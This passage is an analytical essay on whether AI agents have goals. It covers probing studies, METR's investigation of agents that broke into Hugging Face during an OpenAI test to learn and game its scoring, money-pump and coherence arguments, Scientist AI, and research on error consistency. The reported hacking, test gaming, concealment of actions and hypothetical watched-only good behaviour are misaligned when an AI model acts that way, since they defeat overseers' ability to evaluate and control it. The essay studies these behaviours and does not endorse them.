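An agent that fails to reach a goal may not care about it, or may be trying and doing badly. One way to tell which is to find out what the agent believes. If Nora confidently walks the wrong way to work with an old map in her hand, we don't conclude that she doesn't want to get there.

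Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model made by OpenAI. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard as one reason to think that behaviour alone is not enough, and their study is a partial reply. The model received a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

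| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Open grids without walls | All of its moves were the best available |
| Mazes with the most walls | 66.6% of its moves were the best available |
| A key that it needed to open a door | It reached the goal in every run |
| A key with no door to open | It picked up the key in 17% of runs |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

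Rotating or reflecting the grids, or exchanging the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the grids. The result with the useless keys is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training to connect keys with making progress in games, but someone who saw only the last test might think that it wanted keys.

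The researchers then looked at the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its next move. They trained a small network, called a probe, to work out from this activity what was in each square of the grid. The probe identified roughly 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls.

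They treated the map the probe recovered as a rough record of what the model believed. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the recovered map. Those moves look like Nora's walk with the old map. Some of the matches must be luck, because there are only four moves and often more than one is good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent on average), so the map can't be an exact picture of the model's beliefs.

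Arghal and colleagues also found traces of a plan. One probe, using the model's activity before reasoning, correctly predicted the model's next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Reasoning seemed to narrow the model's focus. Afterwards, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, but the accuracy of the recovered maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

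It is less clear that any of these internal states *caused* the moves. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer at the places where their probes had worked, its behaviour did not change. They could change it only by altering every layer at once, and only at certain other places in the text. By Davidson's standard, a belief that plays no part in producing an action is not the agent's reason for acting, even if we can read that belief.

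The researchers also already knew the goal because they had put it in the instructions. They trained the probe to label each square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or empty padding. If the model had been pursuing something else, a probe with those labels could not have identified it.

### What did the agents want?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The technology news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that they did it to steal solutions to the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program into passing them.

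The investigators relied largely on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. They had other AI agents sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven gave reasons related to the scoring, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. Sixty-six mentioned getting shared resources or login details that might be useful later, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

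Most of the agents therefore had both of the main motives, like Larry with his haircut and his cream soda, and we still need to know which one they acted on. The AI sorters judged that the scoring was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR adds that many agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution. This supports its conclusion, because an agent that believes there is no solution to find is probably not looking for one.

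But METR also says the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully, and that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. The sorters were copies of a model that had taken part in the break-in, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the sorters lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

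The written reasoning might be misleading too. The agents showed little interest in disguising it, which is somewhat reassuring, although many wanted to disguise what they had done. Often they had no clear idea how breaking in would help and just hoped to find something interesting, so in those cases there may be no more exact motive to discover.

A better way to find out what mattered most to the agents would be to rerun the test and tell them exactly how the scoring worked. If they still broke in, they must have wanted something else as well. METR could not try this on the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it to researchers.

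These agents at least wrote down their reasons in words people could more or less follow. A far more capable mind might reason in a form nobody could read, or write its reasons to suit whoever was reading them. An experimenter could still change what it stood to gain and watch what it did, but the result would be informative only if the mind did not realise it was in an experiment.

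## Do minds become more purposeful as they become more capable?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went to a lot of trouble to find out how OpenAI's test scored them, whereas a pocket calculator doesn't try to achieve anything. Comparisons like this suggest that minds become more purposeful as they become more capable, and therefore that a mind far more capable than ours would pursue its aims far more single-mindedly than we do.

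### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that minds become more purposeful as they become more capable. He imagines an agent that has goals and can improve itself. If its goals conflict, it will sometimes undo its own work, as if Anscombe's man with the pickaxe were making holes in a pipe he was also trying to mend. Because it then gets less of what it wants, it has a reason, by its own standards, to make its goals consistent. Omohundro thought it would try to turn them into a utility function and choose whatever had the highest expected utility.

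It would also have a reason to keep the function as it is. Omohundro describes an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be happy with the change, but the agent has to decide while it still loves books, so it will try to stop the arsonist.

This argument applies only to agents that already have goals. Lotze's spirit, which knew everything and preferred nothing, would have no conflicts to resolve and no reason to acquire preferences. For an agent with goals, the argument shows only that consistency has some value. People who pay for a gym they never visit often know they are doing so, but don't cancel because it is a bother. A more capable mind would find it easier to reconcile its goals, but it might also have more of them.

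### Paying to go round in circles

A money pump is the usual way to show that inconsistency is costly. Suppose Max prefers a poncho to an umbrella, a raincoat to a poncho, and an umbrella to a raincoat. He will always pay £1 to swap one for another he prefers. He starts with an umbrella and £10, and a trader makes him three offers.

| The trader offers | Max then has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| A poncho for his umbrella and £1 | A poncho | £9 |
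| A raincoat for his poncho and £1 | A raincoat | £8 |
| An umbrella for his raincoat and £1 | An umbrella | £7 |

Max has paid £3 to get back to where he started, and the trader can begin again. After ten exchanges, Max has no money left. The trick wouldn't work on Nora, who likes umbrellas best, then raincoats, then ponchos. Once she has an umbrella, she won't pay for anything else.

Max could protect himself by looking ahead. Suppose he knows that the trader will make these three offers and then leave. If he gets the raincoat, he will exchange it for the umbrella, so accepting the second offer means ending up with the umbrella and £7. He would rather keep the poncho and £9. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and goes home with something he prefers to what he had. Philosophers have designed money pumps that work even against some agents who look ahead, and Johan Gustafsson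 defends several of them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

People who write about the risks of AI have often combined the money pump with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
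- **Continuity.** No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds.

The theorem states that such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Max breaks the condition of transitivity. The combined argument is then:

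1. Someone could exploit any agent that does not choose as if it were maximising expected utility.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not let anyone exploit it.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that we learn almost nothing from this conclusion, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, if a robot only twitches, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other. The robot then maximises utility perfectly. Max does too if the utility function assigns the highest number to a life spent exchanging rainwear. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has a similar problem with predictable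 agents.

If we require a utility function to be about outcomes, such as what Max ends up wearing and how much money he has, then his exchanges are a waste whatever he thinks of them. That requirement is reasonable for an agent that cares about outcomes, but the argument was supposed to establish that capable agents do. Shah thought capable AI systems might still pursue goals for other reasons, for example because people want to build systems that do.

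In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first premise. The theorem describes agents that meet the four conditions, and it implies nothing about whether agents that don't meet them can be exploited. To establish the premise, we need a separate money pump for each condition, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

William Mann's example of Teresa, who is torn between a career in opera and work with the dying poor of Calcutta, shows how incomplete preferences can leave someone worse off. If she were indifferent between the two, an extra performance of *Tosca* would decide the matter in favour of opera. It wouldn't, so her preferences are incomplete. Suppose she has the opera career with the extra *Tosca*. She has no objection to exchanging it for Calcutta, or to then exchanging Calcutta for the opera career without the extra *Tosca*.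 But if she makes both exchanges, she ends up with something worse than what she had.

Thornley proposes that she follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She can accept Calcutta, but then she must refuse the ordinary opera career, because she gave up a better one. The rule protects her from this kind of exploitation and leaves her preferences as incomplete as before. If nobody had offered her the extra *Tosca*, she could have chosen either Calcutta or ordinary opera, so refusing ordinary opera now doesn't show that she prefers Calcutta. Her rule makes an earlier choice affect a later one, as Bratman's intentions do, and it would be useful even to an agent that could think instantly.

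Thornley has since proposed deliberately training AI systems to have incomplete preferences. If an AI system has no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, it may not try to resist shutdown.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales also concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks that working out why can help us model advanced AI. One weakness is that an agent can be exploitable without ever being exploited. A capable agent will presumably avoid expensive tricks that it is likely to meet, but that doesn't mean it will arrange its preferences to defeat every possible trick. Max's odd preferences lose him no money if nobody in his town trades in rainwear.

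### Getting the house finished

A stronger argument for purpose in capable minds rests on what long tasks require, rather than on exploitation. Suppose Nora hires an agent to get her parents' house built by December. The brick supplier goes bankrupt in March, the bricklayer breaks his leg in May, and the council objects to the roof in August. To get the house finished anyway, the agent must notice each setback and find another way to the same result. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be very dangerous, argued in 2023 that an agent that keeps doing this wants something, at least in the sense that matters for predicting it. If he is right, any agent that completes long, difficult tasks must steer towards outcomes.

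This seems right to me. The replies to the money pump don't affect it, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still be determined to finish a house. It also fits the intentional stance, since the easiest way to predict that the agent will look for another bricklayer is to suppose that it wants the house finished.

But the agent's aim may last only as long as the job. A builder can be determined to finish a house, and then just as determined to finish a bridge for somebody else, without having a larger purpose that both jobs serve. So the argument supports the claim that more capable agents will pursue outcomes more effectively, but it gives less support to Omohundro's picture, in which everything an agent does serves one utility function that it also protects.

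### A mind that only explains

The house argument applies only to minds that carry out tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues suggested in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that we could instead build a very capable mind that explains and predicts things but doesn't pursue goals. They call it Scientist AI.

It would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. If several theories fitted the data equally well, it would take all of them into account rather than rely on one. The system would be a little like AIXI without rewards.

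Ordinary language models are first trained to imitate human writing, and people write with aims. If a shopkeeper writes that his umbrellas are the best in town, a model that imitates him learns to make similar claims. Scientist AI would instead treat the sentence as evidence about the shopkeeper, who probably wants to sell umbrellas. Bengio has compared Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

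Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI could help scientists with their research and guard against more dangerous AI. Whenever an AI agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and people could arrange to block it if the probability was too high.

One objection is that finding things out often involves doing things. A chemist has to choose which experiment to run, and even a mathematician has to choose which line of thought to follow. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that partly for this reason, agents would outcompete systems that only answer questions. Defenders of Bengio's view could let the system recommend the most informative experiment for people to run, which would give it something like a narrow aim.

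A more practical worry is that somebody could easily turn Scientist AI into part of an agent. A politician could ask it which speech would win the most votes, give the speech, and ask again the next day. A short program could do the same thing without the politician. Scientist AI might still have no purpose, but the system as a whole would, so safety would depend on who could use Scientist AI and for what.

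Predictions can also change what they predict. If everyone trusts the system and it announces that a bank will probably fail, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, whereas if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank will survive. Either prediction would be accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't determine which one to make. People could ask instead what would happen if nobody heard the answer, but they usually want to know what will happen when they do hear it.

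Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The leading AI companies have meanwhile put much of their effort into agents, so in 2026 Scientist AI is an alternative to what the industry is doing. The objections to Scientist AI concern how useful and safe it would be, and they don't show that understanding produces aims.

### Three kinds of consistency

Researchers have also run experiments to test whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. They use "coherent" in different senses, and an agent can be coherent in one sense but not in another.

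| What is consistent | Someone who has it | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Nora, who ranks umbrellas above raincoats and raincoats above ponchos | Max |
| Errors | A man with a slow watch, who is ten minutes late every day | A man who is late by a different amount every day |
| Aims in different settings | A woman who is honest at work, at home and with strangers | A woman who is honest at work and cheats at cards |

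A man whose watch runs slow may be late every day without wanting to be. Consistent errors can come from a wrong aim, but also from a wrong belief or a lack of skill.

### What language models prefer

The best-known study of preferences is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They repeatedly gave language models a choice between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. The more capable models' answers fitted such a function better and contained fewer circular preferences like Max's. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they grow.

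Later studies partly confirm this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. A ranking based on some of a model's choices predicted its other choices correctly 94.4 per cent of the time on average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used realistic tasks to study what models chose rather than what they said they preferred. It also found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

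In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the original test was hard enough. They point out that philosophers often see little significance in having a utility function, because it is easy to fit one to a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a man would give up a week's holiday for a treatment that eased his back pain, he should also give it up for one that cured it.

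Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write six variations on each, three of them better and three worse. They compared each of the seven versions with 30 other statements, twenty times per pair. A model passed on a given comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. They report these results for the GPT-5.4 family:

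| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models were more consistent when they had time to reason, and the largest was less consistent than the mid-sized one. This is some evidence against the view that models' preferences become consistent simply because the models are larger, but it covers only three models from one company.

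The test is also strict. A model fails if it picks one version 50 per cent of the time and a slightly better version 48 per cent of the time, however sensible its other choices are. This may explain why the same kind of model can look consistent in one study and inconsistent in another, since a utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still miss many small reversals.

A model's ranking may also have little effect on what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks, and found no reliable effect. If a woman said she would love to visit Rome, but the offer of a free trip didn't make her work harder, we might suspect that she didn't care very much. She might also have been working as hard as she could already. Either way, consistent answers don't show that a preference causes any action,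 as Davidson's account requires.

Maximising expected utility requires consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences. For example, the probability that Nora is late should equal the probability of rain times her probability of being late if it rains, plus the probability of dry weather times her probability of being late if it is dry. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' estimates follow this rule. GLM's estimates broke it in different directions as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove most of the inconsistency. DeepSeek's estimates followed it exactly on most questions but persistently broke it on a few, where averaging would not help. Persistent inconsistency is worse for a system that builds conclusions from many such estimates.

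### When models fail, do they fail in the same way?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), now a researcher at Anthropic, used a similar distinction in an essay to question Omohundro's picture. He argued that fears about misaligned AI assume that a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent" and pursue one goal relentlessly. He noted that people, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims.

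To test this on AI systems, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a consistent part and a random part. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times. The *bias* measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and the *variance* measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Their measure is the random part's share of the total:

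$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A is right, and we ask three models ten times each. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the rest, and measure the gap between two answers by adding up the squared differences. (Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version with logarithms, but found similar results with this one.)

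| Answers in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The average answer in the middle row is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its gap from the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

The model that is nearly always right has the highest error-incoherence. Most people would say that it was behaving very consistently, but the measure covers only the make-up of its failures and ignores its successes. If a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question is simply the proportion of times it is right. So a model that starts to get a hard question right occasionally, after always giving the same wrong answer, will become more "incoherent"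 by improving. (For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the bias and variance of all the questions before dividing, so a few stubborn mistakes can bring the figure down.)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

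| What the researchers compared | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions that took longer reasoning, or tasks that took more actions | Higher |
| Longer and shorter attempts at the same question | Higher for longer attempts, with similar accuracy |
| Larger allowances for reasoning | Slightly lower for most models |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | The same or higher, though the trend was noisy |
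| Larger networks imitating the step-by-step procedure | Higher |
| Averages of several answers | Lower |

The small networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As the networks grew, their knowledge of where the lowest point was improved faster than their ability to move steadily towards it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that random slips build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers corrects them, but an agent acting in the world often can't do this. After sending the wrong email, for example, it can't average that email with others it might have sent.

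They concluded that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks probably won't serve any stable goal, and may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong aim. But they warned that a system can consistently pursue a badly chosen goal if people train it to.

### Objections to the hot mess

Soon afterwards, the blogger RobertM published a detailed criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected that the paper gave "incoherence" a technical meaning but drew conclusions that relied on the ordinary one. In his example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it hardly ever makes a mistake and could very effectively pursue a goal contrary to human interests. He also thought that the results on model size were mixed at best, and that we can't learn much about systems with the wrong aims from small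 networks that fail through lack of ability.

The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured. They revised their summary to make clear that this measure is separate from how often a model fails and from how consistent it is when it succeeds. But one of them defended the main conclusion, arguing that if a model's rare failures are random, different copies of it won't all pursue the same unwanted goal, which is better than if they did.

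This reply is reasonable for failures that show up as errors on the test. But a model might behave perfectly whenever researchers are watching and pursue something else when they aren't. The researcher replied that a deceptive model "maps cleanly" onto consistent errors, because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted result. That is true if we can observe the result. But a model that misbehaved only when unobserved would make no errors of the relevant kind on the tests, so there would be nothing to divide into bias and variance.

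*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning, which the researchers regard as their most reliable. Hard questions take longer, so the length of the reasoning might only reflect the difficulty of the question. Hägele and colleagues had addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The critic answers that a short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. If so, the finding would reflect the questions and not the models. I think the finding would still matter in practice, since an agent that has to reason at length would be less predictable when it failed. But it would be weaker evidence about what sort of minds these are.

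Other studies from 2026 show that the answer depends on which repetitions we compare. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave models groups of four similar problems. When a model failed one, it was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others in the group. Gemini 4 Carbon passed all four in 80.5 per cent of groups, compared with the 77.4 per cent expected if its failures were unrelated, so its failures look fairly random. But different models tended to fail on the same problem. In one group that tested spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, and they rarely failed the other three. Something about that version presumably misled them all, since it would be odd to say that all 15 shared an aim.

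*MortarBench* (2026), a test based on mortgage applications, found more consistent failures. It asked each question twice with different documents. Models were between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. *MortarBench* treats these repeated errors as a sign of consistent false beliefs. But a model that knows the answers to easy questions and guesses at random on hard ones would also often get both versions of a hard question wrong, which may explain some of the effect.

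Errors can also be consistent within a single attempt, a possibility Hägele and colleagues did not study. *CLASHarness* (2026) examined computer-using AI agents in situations where they may come into conflict, and checked several things about each attempt. The agents tended to pass every check or fail at least four, and they failed one, two or three less often than they would have if the failures had been independent. This suggests that they misunderstood whole tasks rather than making unrelated mistakes.

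*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay. Four people listed 60 things, including AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The coherence group gave lower rankings to the things that the intelligence group ranked higher. The survey mostly shows how people use these words, but one comment on RobertM's criticism suggests a good explanation of the result. The survey asked how well a single fixed goal explained each thing's behaviour and how far the thing undermined itself. A single goal explains a thermostat's behaviour well because a thermostat has only one thing to do. A large company can pursue many projects skilfully without their adding up to one goal.

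### The same aims in every setting

Even a model with consistent preferences and few errors might pursue different aims in different situations. AI companies try to prevent this by training their models to have a stable character. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, says this training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

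Lindsey's observation is evidence that a capable model doesn't automatically carry what it has learned from one setting to another, which we might expect it to do if capable minds naturally settled on one set of aims. But it doesn't show that the model has no stable aims. Perhaps the training didn't carry over because it conflicted with something more stable in the model, just as a new manager's rules may change how people behave only in meetings.

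Some training does carry over to new situations. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained older Claude models to advise people on difficult ethical situations, and that the models then behaved much better themselves in a test that put them in very different situations. Stories about AI systems that behave admirably also helped, as did documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow. Teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others worked better than demonstrations of good behaviour, which were often not enough. This makes sense by Anscombe's standard, since an agent that has learned only what to do has no answer to the question "Why?" that it can apply in a new situation.

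OpenAI notes evidence that a model that learns a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to misbehave in other ways too. It seems that models can acquire something like a general character from narrow lessons, but that their trainers can't yet reliably choose which lessons will have this effect.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that discussed different sets of principles, then used identical lessons to teach both how to behave. The models drew different values from those lessons. Similarly, two equally clever apprentices might watch the same carpenter throw away a cracked board, and one might conclude that she cares about safety and the other that she cares about appearances.
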